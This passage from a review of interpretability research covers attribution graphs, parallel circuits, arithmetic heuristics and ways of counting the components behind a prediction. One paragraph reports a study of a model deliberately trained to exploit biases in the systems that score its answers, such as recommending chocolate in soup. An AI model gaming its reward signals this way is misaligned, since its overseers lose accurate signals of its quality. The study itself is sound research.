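The division into subject and relation heads is also less clear in a larger model. In Pythia-6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues found that head 26.6 attended to the relation but still raised the logit of the athlete's own sport. They suspected that an earlier head had moved information about the athlete to the word "sport". When they stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, head 26.6 raised the same sports for every athlete. Information about the subject and the relation had therefore mixed before it reached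 this head.

### How an attribution graph shows parallel paths

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a way to draw such paths for a single prompt. They train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks. Its units, called features, are active on relatively few inputs, and many correspond to a recognisable concept such as "Texas". A feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to several later blocks, so some repeated steps merge into one.

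For the prompt under study, the researchers keep the attention patterns and the normalisation fixed at the values from the original run. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the model exactly, they add an error term to fill the gap. The combined system then gives the same output as the model on that prompt, and the influence of one feature on another is linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

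$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the next feature's input. All the edges into a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold that determines whether it becomes active. The researchers then discard nodes and edges with little influence on the answer and group similar features by hand.

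This construction makes contributions additive, so a graph with several paths is weak evidence that the model has several mechanisms. The graph also treats the attention patterns as fixed and doesn't explain how they arose. Interventions in the original model give better evidence. Ameisen and colleagues usually reverse the sign of a group of features and measure the effect on other groups and on the output. This disturbs the model more than setting the features to zero, and it can push the model into an unusual state.

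They applied the method to an 18-layer model that completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The graph had a path from "Michael Jordan" to features for basketball and another from "sport" to features for sports in general. Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly reduced the logit for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other path. This matches the account Chughtai and colleagues gave for a different model, and the method used here doesn't sort heads by where they attend.

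Lindsey and colleagues used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku and described parallel mechanisms as "the rule, not the exception". They found the method satisfactory for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes, so their claim may not hold for prompts the method can't explain.

### Two routes to "Austin"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to raise "Austin". The graph also has direct positive connections from the Dallas features to "Austin", so the model could be both working out the state first and using a learned association between the two cities.

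The interventions strongly support the two-step route:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for naming a capital. The model then named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it continue with something other than a capital.
- Replacing the Texas features with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

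The last result also limits how strong the direct route can be. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so any direct push towards "Austin" remained, but the altered state features outweighed it. However, the researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features, so the result doesn't measure the routes' normal relative strength.

None of these interventions isolates the direct route. Suppressing the Dallas features affects both routes, because both start with them. A cleaner test would suppress the Dallas features while holding the Texas features at their usual level. If the logit for "Austin" still fell, that would show that the direct connection has its own causal role. The two-step route has good evidence, but without such a test, it is unclear whether the direct connection in the graph is a separate mechanism.

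A weaker path can still decide the answer, as another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases suggests. They studied a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to favour known biases in the systems that score its answers, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features representing these biases contributed only weakly, less than general recipe features did, but suppressing them by reversing their sign still changed the answer to "vegetables". This would be expected if several contributions together put one answer slightly ahead of the alternatives, although reversing a feature's sign could exaggerate its importance.

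### The size and the last digit of 36 + 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum and another works out its last digit. The first combines "about 36" with "about 60" to get "about 92". The second combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". If "about 92" means anything from 87 to 97, the only number that satisfies both is 95.

The interventions separate these paths much better than they separate the two routes to "Austin". When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for the final 6, the last-digit path was disabled, most of the size path stayed intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the features for the two numbers' approximate sizes disabled the size path and left the last-digit path alone.

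An answer of 98 is consistent with the model keeping the size and adding 9 to 9 for the last digit. By that logic, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, because 6 plus 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The experiments do show that the last digit can be wrong while the size stays nearly right.

A second experiment changed the last digit in a more predictable way. Lindsey and colleagues used the end of an academic citation, "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995". The volume number is 36, and the year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the model can find the publication year by adding them. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" features with "9 plus 9" features, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Suppressing the "6 plus 9" features had only a weak direct effect on the output. Most of their influence passed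 through later features that represent the sum.

The addition paths therefore pass the intervention check, and intervening on each one produces a different kind of error. Evidence from ordinary mistakes would strengthen the case. If the paths are separate in normal use, some of the model's wrong sums should be close to the right number but have the wrong last digit, and others should have the right last digit but be off by ten.

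The two paths also combine before the output, in late features that represent a sum ending in 95 and make the final answer more likely. Adding up each path's direct contribution to the output would leave out this step.

### Arithmetic as many small rules

Nikankin and colleagues had already described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics" in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). In their account, individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers, such as a result within a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that fit. The model produces the right answer because that answer fits more of the active heuristics than any other, so no neuron needs to calculate the sum.

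Ameisen and colleagues found similar rules among the features of newer models and traced how these rules build on one another. Almost no features represented the full solution until the last few layers, so the researchers describe a "graph of heuristics", in which simple rules about the inputs feed more specific rules about the result.

There is no obvious way to count these rules. In the smaller 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on two-digit addition. Many differ only in the range of numbers they respond to. Each would fail on different inputs, but counting each as a mechanism would make the total almost meaningless. Grouping features by what they calculate gives a much smaller number, but it still depends on the researcher. For 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues describe three main paths, one for a rough estimate, one of moderate precision, and one for the last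 digit. Lindsey and colleagues' simpler account has two.

Ameisen and colleagues discuss work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that models represent a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only those representations preserved much of the model's ability to add. The results fit a method called the Clock, which places numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Calculations on several circles then combine to favour one answer.

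In small networks, the Clock can run alongside a different algorithm. Zhong and colleagues trained networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do, and reported the results in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). Some networks learned the Clock, some learned a method the researchers called the Pizza, and some ran several algorithms in parallel. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and uses its direction to find the answer. On a circle of radius 1, if the two positions have angles $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$, the midpoint's distance from the centre is

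$$\left|\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right|.$$

This distance is 0.996 for positions 10° apart but only 0.087 for positions 170° apart, where the direction gives a weak signal. The Clock does not have this weakness, so the two algorithms meet the second check mathematically, because one fails on a class of inputs that the other handles. However, these networks learned a single task from scratch, so they show that training can produce parallel algorithms, but not how common such algorithms are in language models.

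### Answers during longer reasoning

The additive view has also influenced research on chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. In *How to Think Step-by-Step* (2024), Dutta and colleagues studied Llama-2 7B on reasoning problems about fictional categories. They report several parallel pathways that write the answer, some taking it from the original question and others from the reasoning the model has already written. The attention heads that write the answer are mainly in the later half of the network.

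Several heads writing the same answer is weak evidence of several mechanisms, as heads 16.20 and 21.9 illustrate. The paths' use of different parts of the text is better evidence, because it suggests that they fail under different conditions. A mistake in the written reasoning should cause errors in a path that uses that reasoning, but not in one that uses only the question.

Work on newer models shows that two important parts of a computation may also run in sequence. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, studied how Gemma-2 models learn a task from examples in the prompt, such as several countries followed by their capitals. One subcircuit processes each example separately and combines the results at the end. Another lets earlier examples influence how the model represents later ones.

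In the 2-billion-parameter model, the first subcircuit alone kept at least 85% of the full accuracy on three of five tasks, but less than 60% on the other two, capitalising words and naming capitals. When the connections between examples were restored and the prompt contained ten examples, the circuits recovered at least 90% of full performance, as they did in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions. Those connections mostly act in the lower layers, where they change the representations that the first subcircuit later combines. Removing them can greatly reduce accuracy even though they don't supply a separate share of the answer's logit.

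## The view that a few dozen components carry each token

Chughtai and colleagues divided a token's logit among a few groups of heads and feed-forward blocks. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, works with much smaller parts and argues that only a few dozen of them carry any one prediction. On this view, counts in the thousands are mistaken because they ignore the signs of the contributions. Contributions to a logit can be positive or negative, and most of them cancel, but these counts include the ones that cancel. The paper is a single-author preprint from September 2026, and most of its detailed measurements come from one small model.

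Oskin trained that model from scratch on web text, using the architecture of GPT-2 small. The components are single neurons and single attention channels. Each head has 64 channels, and each channel adds a scaled fixed vector, as a neuron does. Each of the model's 12 layers has 3,072 neurons and 768 channels, for a total of 46,080 components.

### Three ways to reach 90%

Let $\kappa_i$ be the direct contribution of component $i$ to the predicted token $t$. Oskin measures it relative to the average token, by subtracting the mean $\bar u$ of all the tokens' vectors:

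$$\kappa_i=\frac{c_i\cdot(u_t-\bar u)}{\sigma}.$$

The question is how many components it takes to reach 90% of the total, which depends on what the total is. Write $\kappa_{(1)}$ for the largest contribution, $\kappa_{(2)}$ for the next, and so on, and write $|\kappa|_{(i)}$ for the same ranking by size alone. Each count is the smallest $n$ that satisfies its condition:

$$\text{net:}\quad \sum_{i\le n}\kappa_{(i)}\ \ge\ 0.9\sum_i\kappa_i$$

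$$\text{positives only:}\quad \sum_{i\le n}\kappa_{(i)}\ \ge\ 0.9\sum_i\max(\kappa_i,0)$$

$$\text{absolute:}\quad \sum_{i\le n}|\kappa|_{(i)}\ \ge\ 0.9\sum_i|\kappa_i|$$

Suppose three components contribute +5, +3 and +1, a thousand contribute +0.05 each, and another thousand contribute −0.05 each.

| Count | Total | 90% of the total | Components needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 9 | 8.1 | 3 |
| Positives only | 59 | 53.1 | 885 |
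| Absolute | 109 | 98.1 | 1,785 |

The three large components add up to 9, which is enough for the net count. The positives-only count needs another 44.1, which takes 882 small components, and the absolute count needs another 89.1, which takes 1,782.

Oskin found the same pattern in the trained model. Across 115 predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 30%, the median prediction needed 53 components by the net count, 11,974 by the positives-only count and 23,971 by the absolute count. Less confident predictions needed more components, and Oskin presents the results as describing only confident predictions.

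The argument for the net count is that contributions that cancel don't explain why the token scored highly. But the arithmetic doesn't determine which contributions cancel which. In the toy case, 180 of the small negative components could cancel the three large positive ones, since $180\times0.05=9$. The other 820 would cancel 820 small positive components, and the remaining 180 small positive ones would supply the whole net of 9. On this pairing, 162 small components supply 90% of the net and the three large ones supply none of it. The net count is small partly because it is defined as the size of the smallest set that reaches the target.

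The count hardly changes whether the target is 80% or 99% of the net contribution, but this is weak support for the count. In this model, the negative contributions add up to about 20 times the net, so the positive ones must add up to about 21 times the net. As components are added from most positive to most negative, the running total quickly passes 90%, 99% and 100% of the net, climbs to about 2,100%, and then falls back to 100% with the negative ones. The 53 components supply only around 4% of all the positive contributions.

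The net count can also fall because the negative contributions grow. If the small negative components in the toy case contributed −0.055 instead of −0.05, the net would drop to 4, and the +5 component would by itself exceed 90% of the net. Something similar happened in one of the five successful training runs, where four attention channels in layer 1 added nearly the same large vector at every position. The net count dropped to one or two components, although the model was as confident as in the other runs. When Oskin subtracted each component's average output, the count returned to 94.

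*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), which Oskin cites, gives a related warning. When the paper's method divided contributions by a small net total at one layer after another, its ranking of components became no better than chance. Oskin replies that the 53 comes from a single sum at the output, with no repeated division. This keeps errors from compounding across layers, but a single net total can still be close to zero.

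### Removing the largest contributors

To test whether the highest-ranked components matter more than the thousands of small ones, Oskin removed the top $k$ components at the position where the model was predicting and reran the model. With $k=128$, nearly every prediction changed, while removing 128 random components changed at most about 5%.

Comparing the net ranking with other sensible rankings is a better test than comparing it with random components, most of which contribute almost nothing. Oskin measured how much removing components lowered the predicted token's logit, divided by the average change in the logits of other tokens. For 16 components, this ratio was 5.1 with the net ranking, 2.9 with ranking by absolute contribution and 3.0 with ranking by activation strength. The net ranking therefore finds components that matter particularly for the predicted token.

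To find each prediction's breaking set, a set of components whose removal changes the prediction, Oskin next removed the top component, then the top two, and so on, stopping when the token changed. The median size was 13 components, but this covers only 73% of the predictions. For the other 27%, removing the entire set from the net count didn't change the token, so the median for all predictions must be higher than 13. In the earlier removal test, the median prediction changed only when 32 components were gone.

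The 13 components are also not individually necessary. The procedure adds them in order of contribution and never checks whether an earlier one could be put back. It doesn't isolate their contribution either, because the remaining components make up for about half of the expected loss in the logit.

### Building the token from a few components

Oskin then asked how few components can produce the token. The test keeps a set $S$ at one position, sets every other neuron and attention channel there to zero, and lets the members of $S$ recompute their outputs. $S$ is sufficient if the original token still has a higher logit than every other token. The search for such a set has three steps:

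1. **Seed.** Start with the breaking set, or with the whole set from the net count if no breaking set exists.
2. **Repair.** If the token doesn't come out, find the member whose contribution has fallen furthest below its normal level. Add the components that normally supply its input, strongest first, until it recovers. The final prediction counts as a member too, so this step can also add components that contribute directly to the token. Repeat until the token returns or the search reaches its limit.
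3. **Cut.** Measure the margin without each member in turn, and drop as many of the least important members as the set can lose. Repeat until the set can't lose any single member.

The final set is therefore minimal, but a smaller one may exist elsewhere in the network.

Oskin ran the search on 150 predictions. In 12% of them, the model gave the same token even with every component at the position set to zero, so that only the starting vector remained. Oskin excluded these because no components were needed to produce the token. The search succeeded on 115 of the remaining 132, and the median set had eight components, or 0.017% of the model. Eight random components produced the token on none of the 115 predictions, while the eight with the largest contributions produced it on 7%.

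When the search failed, the repair step had gathered an average of 489 components without recovering the token. Oskin takes this as evidence that adding more components isn't enough to pass the test. The median of eight leaves out these failed cases, which were the hardest predictions to rebuild.

In one of the paper's examples, the model predicted "have" with a probability of 33% after "When everything is going well then you just". A related but less thorough search found a sufficient set of 11 neurons and seven attention channels. One neuron in the last layer raises "have", "has" and "had". Only the attention channels can bring in information from earlier words. One of them, in layer 1, does little to favour "have" directly, but removing it from the intact model changes the prediction because later components in the set depend on its output.

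### Whether the search finds what the model uses

Each step of the search checks whether the model still produces the known answer. Oskin accepts that the search can therefore show only that a small sufficient set of components exists, and cannot predict a token in advance.

This also makes random sets a weak control. There are about $5\times10^{32}$ ways to choose eight components from 46,080, far more than there are tokens in the vocabulary. As in Chen and colleagues' counting argument, so many combinations could include small sets even for tokens the model would never produce. A stronger control would run the same search for a wrong token. If that search found equally small sets, the eight components would explain little about why the model produced the right one.

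Some evidence suggests that the sets do more than produce one fixed token. Oskin kept the same components active in a different context, where the intact model predicted a different token. Only 7% of the sets still produced the original token, but 89% produced neither that token nor the intact model's new prediction. Most sets therefore depend on the context, but they are not a general mechanism for answering in other contexts.

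The search can often find more than one set of components for the same prediction. Oskin repeated it starting from random components instead of the breaking set. It succeeded on 85% of predictions, compared with 89% from the usual start, and the median set size was six for both versions on this sample. When both succeeded, their sets had an overlap of 0.31, compared with 0.0004 for random sets of the same sizes. A fifth of the pairs shared no components, so those predictions are overdetermined.

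A small number of components therefore doesn't imply a single circuit. On this point, Oskin's results partly support Chen and colleagues. Oskin's test is stricter in that each set has to rank its token above every other token in the vocabulary, whereas Chen and colleagues' circuits for the "Mary and John" task only have to rank two names. But it is also looser, because each set has to work on only one prompt and at one position.

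### What the sufficient set leaves running

The other positions in the prompt keep working normally during the test. Oskin says this explicitly and claims only that eight components need to be active at the position of the prediction, not that eight could run the whole model. For some tasks the difference is large. In the "Mary and John" circuit, the heads that detect the repeated name act several words before the prediction, so they would keep working and go uncounted if a researcher emptied only the final position.

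Setting components to zero also removes the opposition to the right token. When Oskin kept only the components that the accounting identifies, the model still gave its original token on 33% of predictions under zero ablation, 5% under mean ablation and 3% under resampling. The removal test varied much less, from 74% to 81% across the three replacements.

Oskin checks the smaller sets from the search differently, by replacing the removed components with the output of a fixed linear map, fitted to predict each layer's result from its input. A related search found a median of 18 components with this map, compared with 16 with zeros, so small sets don't depend on replacing the removed components with zeros. However, the comparison excludes the quarter of predictions for which the map alone gave the right token.

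The ranking by direct contribution also overlooks components that matter only through later ones. Oskin lists this as a limitation, but writes in one passage that the repair step recovers such components and in another that they can't enter the final set. The procedure appears to allow them in, since it adds any component that supplies a weakened member of the set. Tracing all those suppliers back through the network gives a much larger set, usually 1% to 3% of the model's components.

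The same ranking favours late layers, whose outputs go almost straight to the final scores. The later half of the model received about twice as much credit as the earlier half. Yet removing the later half's top 16 components changed 32% of predictions, and removing the earlier half's top 16 changed 29%. Ranking by direct contribution therefore greatly exaggerates the difference in importance between the halves. Oskin's remedy is to test the ranking by removing components.

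*Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) also supports this caution. It studied a transformer that writes equations to fit numerical data, and found that direct contributions mainly picked out features that were correlated with the answer but did not cause it. The result may not fully carry over to language models, but the method has the same limitation in both kinds of model.

### Twelve other models

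Oskin applied the same measurements to twelve open models from other organisations, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The middle columns of the table give medians. The last column gives the number of predictions for which the search found a sufficient set, out of the number tried.

| Model | Net count | Absolute count | Breaking set | Sufficient set | Search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
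| GPT-2 124M | 81 | 21,390 | 12 | 6 | 131 of 150 |
| OPT 125M | 31 | 3,291 | 6 | 16 | 141 of 150 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 60 | 39,802 | 8 | 3 | 97 of 150 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 71 | 55,140 | 8 | 4 | 71 of 150 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 208 | 66,695 | 22 | 2 | 134 of 150 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 76 | 62,299 | 14 | 2 | 100 of 150 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 101 | 63,285 | 7 | 6 | 60 of 150 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 136 | 50,564 | 26 | 2 | 121 of 150 |
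| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 132 | 115,729 | 12 | 3 | 65 of 150 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 162 | 122,212 | 14 | 4 | 102 of 150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 210,394 | 9 | 2 | 32 of 60 |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 34 | 2 | 47 of 60 |

The gap between the net and absolute counts appears in every model, not only the one Oskin trained. The net count tends to rise with model size, but much more slowly than the number of components. Random sets of components as small as the sufficient sets never produced the token in any model.

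The sufficient sets are harder to compare. They range from two to 16 components, and the two largest models have medians of two. But the search failed on more than half of the predictions in Llama-3.2 1B and the two smaller Qwen models. If the failed predictions need larger sets, the medians for those three models are too low.

Mistral 7B's median of two in the sufficiency test doesn't mean that the model normally relies on two components. Its net count is 330, and breaking a prediction takes a median of 34 removals. Two components can be enough in the test because all their competitors at that position are switched off, whereas the intact model has to produce the same token with those competitors active.

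Some of the smallest sets also belong to easy predictions. In Gemma-3 1B, a single component was enough for 49 of the 134 successful cases. Oskin examined a separate sample of 37 one-component predictions and found that most were punctuation marks or function words such as "in" and "and". A neuron that produced a full stop in one context often did so in another. The two neurons that produced commas did not do so in other contexts. Each may produce a comma only after a particular word, but two neurons are too few to establish this.

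The twelve models don't include Pythia, on which Bayat Makou and colleagues based their case for one mechanism. In Pythia, a layer's attention heads and feed-forward block process the same input in parallel, but Oskin's method assumes that the block's input includes the heads' output.

According to Oskin, the closest earlier work is *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which traced the answer to one prompt to 257 neurons, narrowed these to 23 by hand, and found one neuron that could change the top prediction. This independently supports the idea that small groups of neurons can matter a great deal. It doesn't confirm the figures of 53, 13 and eight, because the paper used a different selection method and treated attention differently. Oskin's own earlier paper, *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), reported about 1,200 contributors to one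 prediction in a conventional model.

### The push behind the runner-up

If a few dozen components carry the answer, the other tens of thousands may support or suppress rival tokens. Oskin tested this on six models, using 100 pairs of contexts for each. The two contexts in a pair ended in the same four tokens but led to different confident predictions. Each pair therefore had two plausible answers, and the earlier words determined which one the model predicted.

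The losing token received a net contribution 63% to 84% as large as the winner's, while a random token received almost none. In the model that Oskin trained, the net count was 74 components for the winner and 39 for the loser. The winner scored higher because its own components contributed more in that context, by a median of three to five logits across the models.

This makes the figure of 90% less informative than it sounds. Suppose the top token has a net contribution of 10 and the second token has 8.4. A set of components that supplies 90% of the top token's total leaves out 1, which is more than half of the 1.6 that separates the two tokens. The net count therefore shows which components raise the top token above the average token, but not necessarily which ones raise it above the second token.

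Oskin also looked for components that specifically suppress the loser, since these could form an opposing circuit hidden by the net count. In the main model, the loser's negative contributions added up to 0.96 times its positive ones, compared with 0.97 for another plausible token and 1.02 for a random one. Because these ratios are similar, Oskin concludes that the net count doesn't hide an opposing circuit.

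That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary text, which is where Oskin's examples come from. But the comparison uses totals over tens of thousands of components and medians over many prompts, so it could miss a few components that, like the negative name movers, suppress a token only in particular situations.

### Work for later tokens

The remaining components might instead store information for later tokens. To test this, Oskin kept only the components from the net count at one position and compared the result with keeping a random set of the same size. For the token at that position, the selected set reduced the margin by only 10.8, against 36.2 for the random set. For later tokens, up to 512 ahead, the two sets did about equally well. Across nine models, keeping the selected components harmed later predictions between 0.73 and 1.07 times as much as keeping random ones.

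The comparison shows that the selected components are no more useful to later tokens than random ones. It does not establish Oskin's broader conclusion that the rest of the model mostly does not compute information for later tokens. Both versions of the experiment remove almost everything else at the position, so their ratio can't measure how useful the removed components were.

The size of the loss is more relevant. When the model kept only the selected components, its average loss on the next 16 tokens rose by 0.09, which means the probability it gave each correct token was typically about 9% lower. That is a small effect, as we would expect if Oskin's conclusion is right. But the model could still read every other position in the context, and some of them may have held the same information.

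### A fixed map for most of each layer

Oskin favors the explanation that most components maintain the residual stream, carrying information from layer to layer and keeping it arranged so that later components can read it. If so, much of what a layer adds should follow from the same simple rule regardless of the next token.

To measure this, Oskin took the residual stream $x$ as it entered a layer and $x'$ as it entered the next one. A linear map $A$, fitted on one sample of positions, predicted $x'$ from $x$. On a separate sample, the layer's real update was $\Delta=x'-x$ and the predicted update was $\hat\Delta=xA-x$. The score measures how much of the real update lies along the predicted direction:

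$$s=\sqrt{\frac{\sum\langle\Delta,\hat\Delta/\lVert\hat\Delta\rVert\rangle^2}{\sum\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}} .$$

The median score across layers was 74%. A map that could only rotate the stream scored 63%. This agrees with Oskin's earlier paper, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), which described the stream as turning almost like a rigid body between layers, with the answer added separately near the end.

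The part of a layer's update that the fixed map captures is 74% as long as the whole update, which accounts for only 55% of the squared length. The part it misses is at right angles to the part it captures, so by Pythagoras the missed part is about 67% as long as the whole update, nearly as long as the captured part.

When Oskin replaced a single layer's output with the map's prediction, the model gave the same token in a median of 92% of cases, so the map passes on most of what the later layers need to choose the token. With no individual components added back, the maps produced the right token on a quarter of predictions. Oskin acknowledges that the routine part of a layer's work and the part specific to the answer overlap in the residual stream. A component outside the few dozen may therefore do routine work on which the answer still depends.

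## What counts as a second circuit, and how to count them

Oskin reports a median of eight components that are enough to produce a token and a median of 13 whose removal changes it. Both figures are counts of components, not circuits. To get a number of circuits from results like these, researchers have to choose what to count, and there are at least four options for a single prediction.

| What to count | What the number measures |
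|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient sets | How many combinations of components could each produce the token with the others ablated |
| The most sufficient sets that share no member | How many entirely separate routes to the token fit in the network |
| Minimal breaking sets | How many combinations of removals would change the token |
| Classes of circuits, after merging those that pass a swap test | How many of the circuits differ in what they do |

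The number of minimal sufficient sets is easy to inflate, because swapping one minor component for another creates a new set. Requiring that the sets share no components prevents this, but it also rejects real alternatives that share just one early step.

Merging circuits by a swap test takes more than one prompt, because all the sufficient sets give the same token on the original prompt by definition. It is also unclear whether to merge two circuits when one works on the other's prompts but not the reverse, which was the most common result in the earlier comparisons of task variants. For example, a circuit that can add three numbers and one that can add only two could count as one class or as two.

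### Sufficient sets and breaking sets

Suppose four components contribute to a margin. A and B contribute 3 each, and C and D contribute 1 each. The model gives its answer if the contributions of the components left running add up to more than some threshold.

| Sum must exceed | Minimal sufficient sets | Most with no shared member | Minimal breaking sets | Most with no shared member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
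| 2.5 | {A}, {B} | 2 | {A, B} | 1 |
| 3.5 | {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C}, {B, D} | 2 | {A, B}, {A, C, D}, {B, C, D} | 1 |
| 4.5 | {A, B}, {A, C, D}, {B, C, D} | 1 | {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C}, {B, D} | 2 |
| 5 | {A, B} | 1 | {A}, {B} | 2 |

At a threshold of 2.5, A and B are each sufficient, and only removing both breaks the prediction. At 5, only A and B together are sufficient, and removing either one breaks it. Disjoint sufficient sets are redundant because the model can lose one and still answer, but if two disjoint sets each break the prediction when removed, the prediction depends on something in each. An experimenter who finds that removing either A or B alone changes the answer has not found two circuits.

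The contributions are the same in every row, but as the threshold rises, the number of minimal sufficient sets changes from two to five, then three, then one.

A test is monotone if restoring a component to a working set never makes the set fail. Under a monotone test, the sufficient sets and the breaking sets determine each other, because a set is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one component from every breaking set. If a sufficient set shared no component with a breaking set, the prediction would survive removing the breaking set, which contradicts the definition of a breaking set. Conversely, if a set is not sufficient, the components outside it form a breaking set, and the original set contains none of them.

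A hitting set for a list of sets shares at least one member with every set in the list. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) proved in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that, under a monotone test, the smallest circuit is the smallest hitting set for all the breaking sets. Likewise, the smallest breaking set is the smallest hitting set for all the circuits.

This duality limits redundancy because a breaking set must include a member of each disjoint sufficient set. If a breaking set has 13 components, there can be at most 13 disjoint sufficient sets. The true number can be lower. For example, if three components contribute 1 each and the threshold is 1.5, any two of them are sufficient. Breaking the prediction requires removing two components, but no two sufficient sets are disjoint.

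### When the duality fails

Negative contributions make a test non-monotone. If we add a fifth component N, which contributes −3, to the four above and keep the threshold at 2.5, the intact sum is 5 and the model gives its answer. A and B each still reach 3 alone, so {A} and {B} are disjoint sufficient sets. But removing either one from the intact model leaves 2, which is below the threshold, so each is also necessary. The sufficient set {A} contains no member of the breaking set {B}, so the duality no longer holds. Chen and colleagues' two circuits for the "Mary and John" task look much like this, since each ranks the names correctly alone and removing either reduces the full model to chance.

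Self-repair can have the same effect. Suppose one head contributes 2, and a backup head contributes 3 only when the first is off. The backup alone reaches the threshold of 2.5, but turning the first head back on lowers the total to 2, which is below the threshold.

Real circuits sometimes get worse as they grow. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) measures a circuit's error as the distance of its faithfulness from 1. On one subject-verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, the error was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 with more.

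Hadad and colleagues made a test that is monotone by design. They require the circuit to match the model when the components outside it take any values in a continuous range, rather than one fixed value. If the test covers every combination of these values, adding a component to the circuit can't break the match, because the value it computes is one the test already covered. This method requires a formal proof for each candidate circuit. On small image classifiers, finding a circuit this way took between about 3 and 90 minutes on average, compared with less than a second using ordinary sampling. They ran no experiments on language models.

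Without monotonicity, "minimal" also has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues illustrate four of them with a six-node network whose inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1. Node $v_1$ outputs $x_2$. Nodes $v_2$ and $v_3$ both output $x_1$. Nodes $v_4$ and $v_5$ both output $x_1\oplus x_2$, where $\oplus$ is XOR, and $v_6$ always outputs 0. The network outputs the XOR of all six nodes. The duplicates cancel, so the result is $x_2$. A circuit must output $x_2$ for every input. The last column counts the circuits that meet each definition.

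| Term | Requirement | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular member breaks the circuit | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one member breaks it | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller part of it works | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit exists anywhere in the network | 1 |

The set $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ is locally minimal, because removing any one member changes the output. But $v_2$ and $v_3$ only cancel each other, so removing both leaves $v_1$, which works alone. Oskin's search checks only that a sufficient set can't lose any single member, so its sets are locally minimal but might contain smaller sufficient sets. If the test is monotone, every locally minimal set is also subset-minimal.

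### Every subset of 12 neurons

One way to count circuits exactly is to test every subset of a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026) did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* with groups of 12 neurons, each of which has 4,096 subsets. The study is a single-author preprint, and Yavuz describes the results as pilot-scale.

Yavuz starts from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 neurons related to the film, the model answered "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" was 24%. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 91%. Yavuz accepts this as a causal experiment, but points out that it doesn't show how many of the 18 neurons were necessary or whether removing different ones could have had the same effect.

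The 32-billion-parameter model was too large for Yavuz's hardware, so the study used three smaller models and its own set of neurons. Yavuz wrote 20 questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the first step leads to Simba and the second to Scar. The models got almost all of the individual steps right but answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions correctly. Yavuz kept the questions that a model answered correctly with the answer scoring at least 1 higher than the intermediate name, which is Simba in this example.

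For each question, Yavuz looked for feed-forward neurons that reduce the lead of "Scar" over "Simba" when their activations are copied from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Yavuz chose the six with the largest measured effect and the next six by a gradient estimate, then copied the activations for every subset of these 12, always at the last token of the prompt. A subset flips the answer if copying its activations puts "Simba" ahead of "Scar".

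| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest flipping set, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Smallest flipping set for *The Lion King* | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped questions with disjoint flipping sets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

A group of 12 was therefore usually larger than necessary. The neurons' effects were also close to additive. A subset's effect was typically about 80% of the sum of its neurons' individual effects, and a model that scaled this sum explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted by more than Yavuz's threshold, but smaller interactions could have gone undetected because the calculations used low-precision numbers with errors of up to half a logit.

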